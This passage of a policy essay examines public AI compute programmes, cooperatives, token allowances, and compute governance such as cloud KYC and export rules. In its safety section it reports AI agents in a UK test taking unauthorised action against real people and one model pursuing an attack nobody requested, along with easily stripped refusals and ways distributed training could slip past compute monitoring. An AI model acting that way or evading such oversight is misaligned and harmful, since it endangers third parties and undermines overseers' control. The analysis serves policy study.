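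The members do help run it. Empire AI's *Governance* lists nine directors from member institutions and five outsiders, including the chair, Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda. A state agency and the Simons Foundation, which provided the consortium's first computing capacity, have observers on the board. The institutions' representatives also meet weekly to direct operations, according to Harrison in *Institutional member representatives*.

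Empire AI's second phase, Beta, came fully online in August 2026. The University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026) calls it the most powerful academic research computer in the country. The third phase, Gamma, should begin operating in late summer 2028 in a building that officials broke ground on in November, according to the University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026). A new machine every two years or so would solve the replacement problem for as long as the state keeps paying, but CASC lists political and funding dependency as the weakness of this kind of partnership.

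Small colleges get much less from it. In one partnership, Stony Brook University will give 40 undergraduates from two neighbouring colleges a $5,000 stipend and eight weeks of mentoring. CASC warns against "hosting," its term for arrangements in which smaller partners only consume services they did not help design.

California's CENIC AIR gives small colleges a larger role. CENIC is the non-profit network that connects the state's schools and colleges to the internet. Only 14 of California's roughly 400 accredited colleges do enough research that they might be able to afford a team to run their own AI machines, according to Bruch (2026), in *How SDSC and CENIC Are Bringing AI Infrastructure to California's Classrooms*. So colleges buy and own the hardware, while CENIC and the San Diego Supercomputer Center handle operations, security and support for all of them. In March 2026 the system had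 1,044 GPUs on more than 20 campuses.

CENIC AIR is the closest existing parallel to the REA, which supplied engineering and accounting help to cooperatives that owned their own lines. It lacks the REA's loans, so colleges have to find the money for their machines. CENIC (2024) contrasts CENIC AIR's aim of spreading ownership with NAIRR, which allocates computing time.

In 2025 an average of 600 GPUs on CENIC AIR were unallocated at any one time, which CENIC presents as good news for members who want them. That is more than the 435 H100s that half a million students might need for a chatbot, although many of the 600 are probably much less powerful. So many free GPUs during a national shortage suggest that many colleges lack people who know how to use them, much as a third of the farms near a power line in 1940 had no electricity. Some idle capacity is healthy, however, and some of the chips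 may be too old or too scattered for large jobs. Those who do use the system need little computing time. Researchers at three California State University campuses made progress on image processing, immune cells and reptile genomes with modest numbers of GPU-hours.

The Schmidt Science Computing Network relies on a donor. In November 2026 the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences gave the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois $334 million for a system called Garnet, which should open in mid-2027, according to NCSA (2026). At Cao and colleagues' price of $600,000 for a server with eight B200s, the grant would buy about 4,450 chips, more than all the federally supported GPUs on NAIRR's list. The host universities own the machines, and Johns Hopkins and Chicago will also run some. The users have no vote. The centre's previous machine of this class,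 Blue Waters, lasted eight years, and Schmidt Sciences has no duty to replace Garnet, even if it is pleased with the system.

### A cooperative of spare computers

Individuals can also pool their computers. In June 2026, according to the software company Graze, a US export-control order suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from others, so the models went offline for everyone. Graze responded with co/core, a network that lets people run open models on each other's computers.

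Every new user gets a million tokens, the snippets of text by which AI companies measure use. When someone spends tokens, 95 percent go to the owner of the computer that did the work. The network collects the other 5 percent and distributes them as a dividend to all active users at the end of each month.

Suppose 1,000 active users spend an average of 400,000 tokens each a month. The owners of the machines earn 380 million of those tokens, and the remaining 20 million go back to users as the dividend. If the network split the dividend equally, a user without a machine who had already spent the starting million would have 20,000 tokens a month, a twentieth of the average. The scheme therefore favors people who already own good hardware and works poorly for those who most need access.

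Graze acknowledges other limits. The network has only one exchange, so it could stop if that exchange failed. It is also unsuitable for confidential work, such as handling a clinic's patient records.

### Who gets a vote?

Garrido-Merchán rates different kinds of AI institution against Ostrom's principles for a lasting commons. The group that includes NAIRR and EuroHPC does well on monitoring and official recognition but poorly on letting users change the rules, because officials decide who is eligible and how much each person gets. He argues that such programmes can ease the shortage of compute while leaving all the decisions with the people who made them before. The ratings are his own judgement, based on published accounts.

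By his test, the university cooperative gives the clearest vote, though the vote belongs to institutions. At Empire AI, member universities share the board with outsiders whom no user elected. A California college can decide what to buy and could presumably take its machine back. That gives it strong control over its own hardware but does not amount to a vote on rules for the whole pool. The Schmidt network gives users no vote, and Graze describes a dividend for co/core's users but no elections.

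Voting by institution avoids the low turnout that weakens electric cooperatives, because a university can pay someone to attend. But that person may not want what the students want. An administrator, for example, might want to read students' conversations for signs of cheating.

None of Garrido-Merchán's ten types is a straightforward compute cooperative. Most of the groups that share compute and give participants a strong say formed around a particular project. Hospitals, for instance, can train a model together without handing over their patients' records, because each hospital trains on its own data and sends only the resulting model updates.

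Garrido-Merchán also argues that a group that shares only one ingredient of AI is still vulnerable to whoever controls the others. The university cooperative would own servers but depend on other people's models. If the Chinese and European laboratories that publish many open-weight models stopped doing so, the cooperative could keep running its old ones while commercial models improved. Its members could train a large model of their own, as Schneider notes Swiss universities have already done, but that would bring back the expense the plan was meant to avoid.

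### Publicly owned layers

Sitaraman and Pascal call for public data centres, clouds and models, but they are less concerned with citizens' access than with the government's dependence on a few companies, which could raise prices or withhold a service over a political disagreement. They argue that a public system would help even if only public bodies could use it, because companies would know that the government could do the work itself.

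Private customers would benefit mainly from the rule that cloud companies must serve everyone on equal terms. A clinic might then get the price that a large company now negotiates, but $2.35 an hour is still too much for many clinics. Sitaraman and Pascal would also limit foreign ownership, as American law has long done for other infrastructure.

Congress would pay for the public part, and elected officials, courts and the press would oversee it. The authors call the Department of Energy's AI initiative a promising but inadequate start. The Biden administration requested $455 million for it, which is what the biggest technology companies spend on computing clusters in about six hours.

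In its white paper *Public AI*, the Public AI Network (2024) goes further on access, calling for essential AI services to be available to everyone, free or at cost, with the public in ultimate control. Governments would invest in shared computing, data and models, and public utilities would sell services to pay for their upkeep.

Free service would need a permanent subsidy. By Zeoli's figures, an H100 costs $0.40 an hour to run and another $1.55 to pay off over five years at 6 percent. A utility that charged only $0.40 would be cheap and popular, but it could not replace its chips when they wore out or became obsolete. One that charged the full $1.95 could replace them, but its price would be only 17 percent below the market rent of March 2026 and above the rent of October 2025.

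### Tokens for every citizen

In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, Frazier (2026) proposes subsidising users instead of building anything. He wants Congress to guarantee every American a monthly allowance of tokens, which he calls the Token Floor. The Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified providers, and people could spend their allowance with any of them. His example is Maria, an imaginary restaurant owner in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's lawyer and her insurer both use AI against her, while her free chatbot cuts her off after five exchanges.

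The money for a compute allowance could come from a levy on the revenue of large AI companies or from the Universal Service Fund, which already subsidises broadband. Giving each of about 340 million Americans as much compute as the average OpenAI user used at the end of 2025 would take around 300,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6 billion a year at March 2026 rents. But many people already get that much AI free. An allowance ten times as large, which might let Maria run an agent on her accounts, would cost about $60 billion a year and take a fifth of the AI compute the world had at the start of 2026.

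Taking the money from broadband would hurt some of the people the plan is for, since someone without a good connection can hardly use tokens. A levy on the large providers would return much of the money to them. If they paid $6 billion and then sold $6 billion of tokens to the Treasury, their only net cost would be supplying those tokens, which they would probably pass on to paying customers through higher prices.

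The allowance also needs a unit. A million tokens from a small model can cost far less than a million from a leading one, so a guarantee of tokens means little unless the law also says which model. An allowance in dollars would avoid this problem and let people choose between many tokens from a small model and fewer from a leading one.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested "Universal Basic Compute," which would give every citizen a monthly share of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model. Frazier objects that this would leave one company in control. He also doubts Mark Zuckerberg's proposal to distribute access by auction, because an auction wouldn't guarantee access to anyone.

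| | Public data centres and utility rules | Public AI utilities | Token Floor | Universal Basic Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would it supply? | Government computing, models and staff; equal terms from private firms | Computing, data and models for general use | A monthly allowance to spend on AI | A monthly slice of one company's model |
| Who is entitled? | Public bodies and public-interest researchers | Everyone | Every American | Every citizen |
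| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Taxpayers, then the utilities' customers | Large AI companies, or the fund that subsidises broadband | Left open |
| Who funds replacement? | Congress, one budget at a time | The utilities, if their prices allow for it | Private providers | OpenAI |
| Who decides? | Elected officials, courts and agencies | The public, by means still to be settled | The Treasury negotiates with certified providers and users choose among them | OpenAI |
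| Who is left out? | Most individuals and small firms | People without a connection or the skills | People without a connection or the skills | The same people, and anyone who prefers another model |

### Lockwood's objections

In *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), Glenn Lockwood criticized Sitaraman and Pascal's paper almost line by line. He works in the AI infrastructure business and previously worked on government supercomputers as a contractor, and he thought the paper showed little understanding of either field.

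Lockwood mainly objected to Sitaraman and Pascal's expectation that the government could hire experts for less because they believed in the mission. He called this absurd, arguing that a competitive salary would exceed the president's and that the best engineers do not want to work in a slow bureaucracy where poor performers keep their jobs. His objection still holds. CASC reported in 2026 that people who can adapt large models are in short supply, especially at university salaries. But the objection applies most to a government that wants to develop leading models. Running open-weight models takes far fewer specialists, and CENIC AIR shares one support operation among more than 20 campuses.

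Lockwood also argued that the government moves slowly because it works by consensus. Europe's gigafactories support his argument, but Britain's Isambard-AI shows that a government can build quickly when it funds one machine at one university. CASC accepts that shared governance is slower than acting alone. Empire AI avoided some of the delay by starting on computing capacity from the Simons Foundation while it built its own larger facility.

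Lockwood thought the cost made it hopeless for the government to train models that rival the leading ones. That argument looks even more convincing now that the biggest companies are spending $670 billion on clusters in a single year. It hardly applies to the university cooperative or the Token Floor, because neither would train models.

He then asked what would happen to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget. A cluster of 10,000 H100s costs $400 million. If that is financed at 6 percent over five years, each idle day wastes about $260,000, and a 30-day lapse wastes nearly $8 million. The risk is real, since the White House proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half in 2025. A public utility funded by its own sales, like the TVA, would avoid this risk, but financial independence is also one of the reasons Congress lost control of the TVA.

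Lockwood pointed out that the government already works well with companies. For example, a contractor runs the Energy Department's laboratory at Oak Ridge, and companies such as IBM have built supercomputers for the government for decades. Sitaraman and Pascal's worry about relying on private firms has held up better for donated computing, where companies, unlike Oak Ridge's contractor, are not paid to stay. By January 2026, three of the largest private clouds on NAIRR's list had paused their contributions.

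Some of his economic arguments have aged worse. He wrote that AI companies had no clear path to profit and were competing too fiercely to be called monopolies. Model developers still compete fiercely, but the hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute has since risen from 63 to 71 percent. He also doubted that one company owning several stages of the business was much of a threat, because Intel, which makes its own chips, had fallen behind Nvidia, which does not. Google is a strong counterexample, since it designs chips, runs a cloud, trains leading models and owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

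His warning that regulation could push AI companies abroad is harder to judge. An electric utility cannot move away from its customers, but a data centre can serve them from another country. A rule about who may own American data centres would therefore encourage companies to build elsewhere. They would find it harder to avoid a rule on the terms for selling AI to Americans, because it would apply wherever the data centres were.

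Sitaraman and Pascal warned that a company might cut off the government over a political disagreement, and Lockwood asked when a major technology firm had ever done so. But in the shutdown Graze describes, the government's order took the models offline. A public cloud would protect users from a company's decisions but leave them more exposed to the government's. Users who run open-weight models on their own machines are the hardest for either to cut off.

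### A voucher or a loan?

Frazier's tokens are a voucher that helps people buy from existing suppliers, whereas the REA lent money to create suppliers. Most farmers in 1935 could not have used a voucher for electricity because nobody would sell them any. Today almost anyone with an internet connection can buy access to AI from several companies, so the remaining obstacle is price, which a voucher addresses directly.

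Subsidized loans would change who owns compute but hardly make it cheaper, while the Token Floor would make AI free up to a limit without changing ownership. Six billion dollars a year would pay for the smaller Token Floor. The same money could instead cut the interest rate on five-year loans from 6 percent to 3. That subsidy would cost 8 percent of the amount lent, so it could support about $76 billion of loans, enough to buy about 1.9 million H100s at $40,000 each, including a share of the server and network. Universities, towns and cooperatives could own the chips, but they would have to repay the loans, and their users would pay about $1.82 an hour instead of $1.95.

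The chip shortage would limit both vouchers and cooperative loans. While chip supply is fixed, some of the voucher money would go to higher prices, and lending $76 billion at once would increase competition for the same chips. Vouchers are easier to scale back because the Treasury can cut the allowance the next month, whereas a cooperative with loans needs enough paying members for five years.

A government could combine cooperatives with an entitlement to compute. A compute cooperative would be a risky borrower, because its members could leave whenever a rival was cheaper. If people could spend their tokens at a cooperative, it would have a better chance of keeping enough customers to repay a loan. Frazier would let people use any certified provider, so cooperatives would benefit only if they could be certified. If the Treasury negotiated only with companies large enough to sell in bulk,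 cooperatives would get none of the money, and the Token Floor would pay the largest providers to grow.

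## Does wider access to compute make dangerous uses of AI harder to catch?

Subsidised loans worth $76 billion would let universities, towns and cooperatives buy about 1.9 million chips, equal to an eighth of the world's compute at the start of 2026. They could also create thousands of new owners. Today five companies own most of the world's AI compute. That is bad for a clinic that wants a fair price, but it makes it easier for a government to find out who is training powerful models, because it has few companies to ask.

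### Why governments watch the chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and 17 colleagues, gives four reasons why compute is easier to supervise than data or algorithms. It is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because an owner can keep someone off a chip, whereas anyone with a copy of a trained model can pass it on. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and hours. Finally, only a few firms can make the chips.

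Haydn Belfield, one of the 17, later compared the chip and nuclear industries in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He reports that each of the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

Sastry and colleagues think governments could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, steer compute towards useful work, and stop people who break the rules. Research clouds such as NAIRR are already one way to steer compute.

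Governments would rather regulate what a model can do, but they often learn that only after a company has trained it. Belfield explains that they therefore use the size of the training run as an early warning. The usual threshold for extra scrutiny is 10^26 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. Only the few companies that can afford runs above the threshold have extra paperwork.

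Sastry and colleagues also list ways this could fail. Better algorithms and chips let people do more with less compute, some small specialised models may be dangerous, and developers will look for ways around the rules. Monitoring could also invade privacy and concentrate power. Their first safeguard is to exclude small-scale computing, which would exempt nearly everything a public programme for students or clinics does.

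### What cloud providers could do

If the companies that rent out compute monitor how it is used on a government's behalf, the government does not have to inspect every data centre itself. Banks do this with money by checking customers' identities and keeping records, and airlines do it with passengers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose the same role for compute providers in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They worry that governments otherwise depend on what AI developers choose to report about themselves.

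A provider would have four jobs:

- It would protect customers' models and data from theft.
- It would record who used how much compute.
- It would check customers' identities and some of what they tell regulators, such as whether a training run passed the threshold.
- It could refuse or cut off customers who broke the rules.

Providers would also have to report very large training runs to the government.

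Heim and colleagues think that providers could do most of this with information they already collect for billing and maintenance. From patterns of hardware use, providers can probably tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much compute the job has used. They can't tell what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. To check that, they would need the customer's code and data, or new technology that lets customers prove such facts without revealing their code or data.

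The proposal covers providers that let customers use the chips as they like. It excludes services that offer a ready-made model, such as Schneider's university cooperative, which would answer students' questions with open-weight models. The machines on NAIRR's list would provide the kind of service the proposal covers, but few of their jobs would be large enough to matter.

Google and Meta train models on their own chips, so they would be monitoring themselves. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's internal use too, but a company reporting on itself is a weaker check than a provider reporting on a customer.

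### What the law requires

American law contains little of this scheme at the end of 2026. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners who train large models that could help with cyberattacks, according to JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists it as pending since the consultation closed in April 2024. President Trump has since revoked the order on AI that the rule was meant to carry out.

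The strictest duty now in force is an export control. For years the Commerce Department held that letting a foreigner use a computer remotely did not count as exporting it. It took this position in a 2009 opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

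The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips on November 19. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau, China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres and exporters must investigate who owns their customers. Those already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

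Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 / (989 × 16) ≈ 760

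Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the licence requirement by splitting a customer's computing across several sites. Public programmes abroad could pass the threshold too. Isambard-AI, for example, has about seven times as much compute as the threshold, so it would need a licence if it gave more than about a seventh of its capacity to Chinese companies.

Two narrower measures also deal with remote access. A January 2026 rule lets American companies sell certain chips to China if, among other conditions, the buyers screen remote users (Federal Register, 2026). In June, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026).

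All these measures concern foreigners, and mostly China. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to keep records on domestic customers who use about as much compute as the leading developers, but none of the federal measures requires this. The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold, but the duties it triggers fall on model developers. In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought the Act lacked practical ways to catch a developer who broke the rules.

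### How close does an allocation come to a leading model?

A research cloud would create an obvious danger if a user could train a leading model on it without anyone noticing. The size of an allocation shows whether that is possible. Assume that a training run achieves 40 percent of an H100's peak speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Then:

Operations = GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ GPU-hours × 1.4 × 10^18

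The table applies this to the public programmes. It treats every GPU as an H100, which overstates the power of NAIRR's older machines. Its figure for a typical NAIRR project is the 100 million GPU-hours applicants had requested divided by roughly 600 requests, and a few very large requests probably raise that average.

| Computing | GPU-hours | Operations | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
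| A first UK allocation | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 0.01% |
| Average NAIRR request | 167,000 | 2.3 × 10^23 | 0.2% |
| A large UK science allocation | 1 million | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.4% |
| India's promise to Sarvam | 18 million | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25% |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 48 million | 6.7 × 10^25 | 67% |
| The threshold itself | 71 million | 10^26 | 100% |
| A leading run in late 2026 | 1.4 billion | 2 × 10^27 | 2,000% |

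The last row is a projection. Belfield thought training runs could grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4 and 2030, so if they grew at a steady rate, they would have grown 100-fold halfway through that period.

An ordinary research user is far below the threshold. Reaching it would take more than 400 average NAIRR requests, all spent on one model. Isambard-AI would need about a year and a half with no other users, which would be hard for its operators to overlook. Belfield's statement that no academic group could raise the money for such a run still looks right.

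India's promise of 18 million GPU-hours to Sarvam is the exception, since that is enough to train a model on GPT-4's scale. But the government knew what Sarvam was building, and anyone can now download models far more capable than GPT-4.

Specialised models are a more realistic worry. President Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because some might help design dangerous organisms. That is about 71,000 H100-hours, less than half the average NAIRR request or the UK's 200,000-hour allocation. Most biological models serve medicine and basic science, and exceeding the threshold was only a reason for closer attention. Still, a research cloud could add to this risk, though it could hardly add to the risk from a secret frontier model.

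Safeguards built into a model may not last. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models. The filtering worked, but further training might undo it. NAIRR also requires its users to publish their results. That is usually a good rule for publicly funded science, but a biological model above the threshold should be reviewed before release.

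### More providers to supervise

Wider ownership would weaken the choke point that Sastry and colleagues describe. For example, the $76 billion in loans could fund about 2,700 cooperatives with 700 H100s each, just below the size at which the November export rule could apply. A regulator that now deals with a few large companies would have to supervise thousands of small ones, many without a lawyer or a security team. A customer turned away by one cooperative could apply to another.

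The cooperatives' small size would also protect against the worst case. One with 700 H100s would need more than 11 years to reach 10^26 operations. To do it in 100 days, a developer would have to rent all the chips of about 43 cooperatives and make them work together over the internet, which is much slower than training in one building. Belfield lists better distributed training among the developments that would undermine his approach. If it improved enough, each cooperative might see only a modest job, and nobody would see the total unless they all kept comparable records.

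A lender to compute cooperatives could require them to verify their customers and report GPU-hours in a common format, much as the REA required its borrowers to keep standardized accounts. Belfield proposes offering access to scarce chips as a reward for accepting oversight, and cheap public credit could give smaller owners the same incentive.

A public provider also knows more about its users than a commercial one. According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud company has at least its customers' billing details and basic technical data on how they use the hardware. NAIRR has the names of the team members and their institution, and a written account of what they plan to do. The centre that runs the machine can refuse a project or stop a job without losing revenue, whereas a company that depends on a few large customers has a reason to give them the benefit of the doubt.

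This works only if someone checks for dangerous uses. NAIRR's application does not include a safety assessment. Reviewers who know the field may notice a hazard anyway, but the process is mainly designed to find good science and avoid waste. University centres that struggle to hire staff to maintain the machines will also struggle to hire staff to monitor how they are used.

Vetting also carries a political risk, because a committee that can refuse a dangerous project can also refuse an unpopular one. NAIRR's list of favoured research has already changed under a new administration.

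The existing public programmes are too small to change how concentrated compute is. NAIRR's roughly 3,500 federally supported GPUs are at most 0.02 percent of the world's AI compute. Even before these programmes existed, customers rejected by the biggest clouds could turn to smaller GPU providers. The worry about the choke point therefore applies far more to a loan programme on the REA's scale than to a research cloud.

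### When a successful attack costs $168

Monitoring large training runs makes sense if the danger comes from whoever trains the next leading model, but it does much less about people who misuse an existing model.

In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. Its designers had reviewed the network's security and had not deliberately left a way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

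The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Although the result does not show that a member of the public could do the same to a real company for $168, it does show how cheap the computing has become. Thesis9 puts the cost of the fastest of the 12 successful runs at about $50.

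At March 2026 rental prices, $168 would pay for about 71 H100-hours, a millionth of the compute needed to reach the 10^26 threshold. No cloud company would find a job of that size unusual. The provider might be able to tell that the customer was running a model rather than training one, but a bank testing its own defences would look much the same.

The developer of a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra has controls that the cloud provider lacks. OpenAI can monitor how people use the model, block requests and ban accounts. Developers lose these controls when they release a model's weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that people can run copies on private systems that nobody monitors, and that they can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. When AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, refusals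 barely interfered with the tests.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. They were also cheaper. A long attempt at an older and easier simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

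AISI was publishing tests of GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind closed ones, one would match it in the first half of 2027. That could take longer, because AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in 2026. In July, AISI and its American counterpart found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American models.

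AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. In response to the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

Governments could monitor inference as well as training. AISI has found that AI agents solve harder tasks when they can use more compute, so a customer's total use gives some indication of what an agent could achieve, whoever trained the model. But most heavy users are legitimate, and a threshold low enough to catch a $168 job would catch almost everyone. Sastry and colleagues' advice to leave small-scale computing alone is still sensible, even though compute rules will then miss this kind of misuse.

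The fact that some attacks are cheap is a weak argument against public compute. Someone who can do harm with $168 does not need to apply for public compute, which means writing a proposal, waiting for two reviewers and putting a university's name on the project. Refusing allocations to researchers would not stop that person, but it would deprive some defenders of machines, since AISI notes that some safety research depends on access to a model's weights.

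Public programmes do add one risk, that an attacker might take over an account. A first UK allocation of 10,000 GPU-hours would cost about $23,500 to rent, and a thief would use it under the name of a researcher who had already passed the checks. Public providers should therefore check who is logged in at least as carefully as they check who applied.

### What public programmes allow

Public programmes differ in what users may do and in how much they have to explain beforehand.

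| Programme | What may people use it for? | What does the programme know in advance? | Who can stop a job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | Research and courses that involve AI | The project, the hours and the team, in up to three pages | The centre or company that supplies the machine |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | Research and development | The project the applicant describes | The universities that host the machines |
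| IndiaAI Mission | Work by start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | Who is applying for the subsidy, and for what | The private cloud companies that own the GPUs |
| NSF's regional hubs (US) | Whatever each consortium decides | Whatever each consortium asks | Whoever owns the machines |
| University cooperative (proposed) | Study and research by members, perhaps only for approved purposes | Which university the user belongs to | The cooperative's managers |
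| Token Floor (proposed) | Whatever the chosen provider allows | Nothing about the purpose | The chosen provider |

The programmes that give away the most compute per person also ask applicants the most questions, as they should. A student should not have to submit a proposal to get a chatbot's help with an essay, but it is reasonable to expect someone who wants a million GPU-hours to take a day to explain why. The same principle applies within NAIRR, which asks less of people who want only a small start-up allocation.

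Its scale is based on the number of hours requested, but the biological threshold suggests that hours are a poor measure of some dangers. A better form would also ask whether the project involves biological sequences, cyberattack tools or the removal of a model's safeguards. If an applicant answered yes, a specialist would review the proposal, however few hours it requested. The extra questions would take other applicants about a minute.

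NSF's hubs are the most likely to end up with inconsistent rules because each consortium writes its own. An applicant whom one hub refuses for safety reasons might get access through another that doesn't ask about safety. NSF could make a common set of minimum rules a condition of its awards, as the REA required its borrowers to follow standard specifications.

The university cooperative would face a harder choice over the privacy of students' conversations. If universities can read them, they may catch a student who is planning an attack, but thousands of others will be more careful about what they ask, including about their health or politics. Heim and colleagues' distinction between the amount of compute and its content suggests a partial solution. The cooperative could keep conversations private and look only at accounts whose use is far above normal, although it would still miss an attack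 that needs little compute.

Vetting users does not control what their AI agents do. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why one of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5, had pursued an attack nobody asked for. AISI's staff are as well vetted as any user of a public machine, and they were testing for exactly this kind of ability. A university group that runs agents on an allocation will usually have less experience and fewer people watching. For such projects, a rule that blocks agents from the open internet unless the group shows it needs access would probably prevent more harm than a longer application form.

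## Does public compute help outsiders check AI systems?

Public compute could give universities, independent evaluators and public institutes the machines to check what AI companies report about themselves.

A developer that rents a model to a tester can see the tester's questions, raise the price or close the account. It can also change or retire the model, which prevents a second team from repeating the test. A university avoids these problems by running an open-weight model on public machines.

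Outsiders can check an AI company's released models without asking permission, much as Manda and colleagues checked the broadband carriers, but they cannot check its unreleased models this way.

Scientists in other fields want to take part. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues, 2025) reports on an NSF-supported workshop of physicists, chemists, mathematicians and others, who asked for shared computing and for money to study how AI models work and how to make them more reliable.

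### How far behind the universities are

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025. That is about 160 times the size of Isambard-AI and about 250 times the 3,500 federally supported GPUs on NAIRR's list, even counting each of those as an H100. If NAIRR's roughly 900 teams all used those GPUs at once, with no other users, each team would have fewer than four.

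OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) put the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices, enough to rent about 43 H100s around the clock at March 2026 rates. The figure covers the use of finished models and excludes the chips used to train experimental ones.

### What $100 million would buy

Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year. NSF's $100 million for regional hubs cannot go on compute, but if it could, it would support:

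$100,000,000 / ($2,400 × 250) ≈ 167 researchers for one year

Over the programme's five years, that is 33 researchers at a time.

Even 167 is too many for a team that worked as OpenAI's does, because a few people there use far more than the median. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI gave figures for mid-August, when the median researcher used over $600 a day and the 90th percentile was over $7,000. So a tenth of the staff used at least $7,000 and the next four-tenths at least $600, which puts the average at no less than:

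0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940 a day

That is 57 percent above the median. If use was equally uneven in November, the $100 million would cover at most 106 people. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users use as much as $23,000 a day. At that rate, the $100 million would support only 17 of them.

These numbers go out of date quickly. At August's median, $100 million would have supported 667 researchers. Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimates the pace given in its title. Two more doublings would cut the number of researchers from 167 to 42.

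But *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If that continues, the help that costs $600,000 today will cost $60,000 to $120,000 in a year, and the $100 million would then support 830 to 1,670 people. Evaluators can use year-old assistants to write code and sort data, but they have to test the current model.

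The $2,400 figure probably overstates the gap for other reasons too. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and it counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. An outside institute could also use cheaper models, such as the open-weight ones AISI tested.

### Where public machines help

Much safety research does not need a leading model. Someone who wants to know whether a model's safeguards survive further training can start with a small open-weight one. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so further training of an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes:

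6 × 8 billion × 1 billion = 4.8 × 10^19 operations

An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed does that in about 34 hours, for $80 at March rental prices. A first UK allocation of 10,000 GPU-hours would cover almost 300 such runs. Most university departments could pay for a few runs without a public programme, and they are more likely to be short of people who know what to test.

Large open-weight models are harder to check. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 13 H100s just to hold its weights, which in practice means two servers with eight H100s each. Few departments have two such servers to spare. The UK allocation would cover both for 26 days, which is long enough for a serious evaluation.

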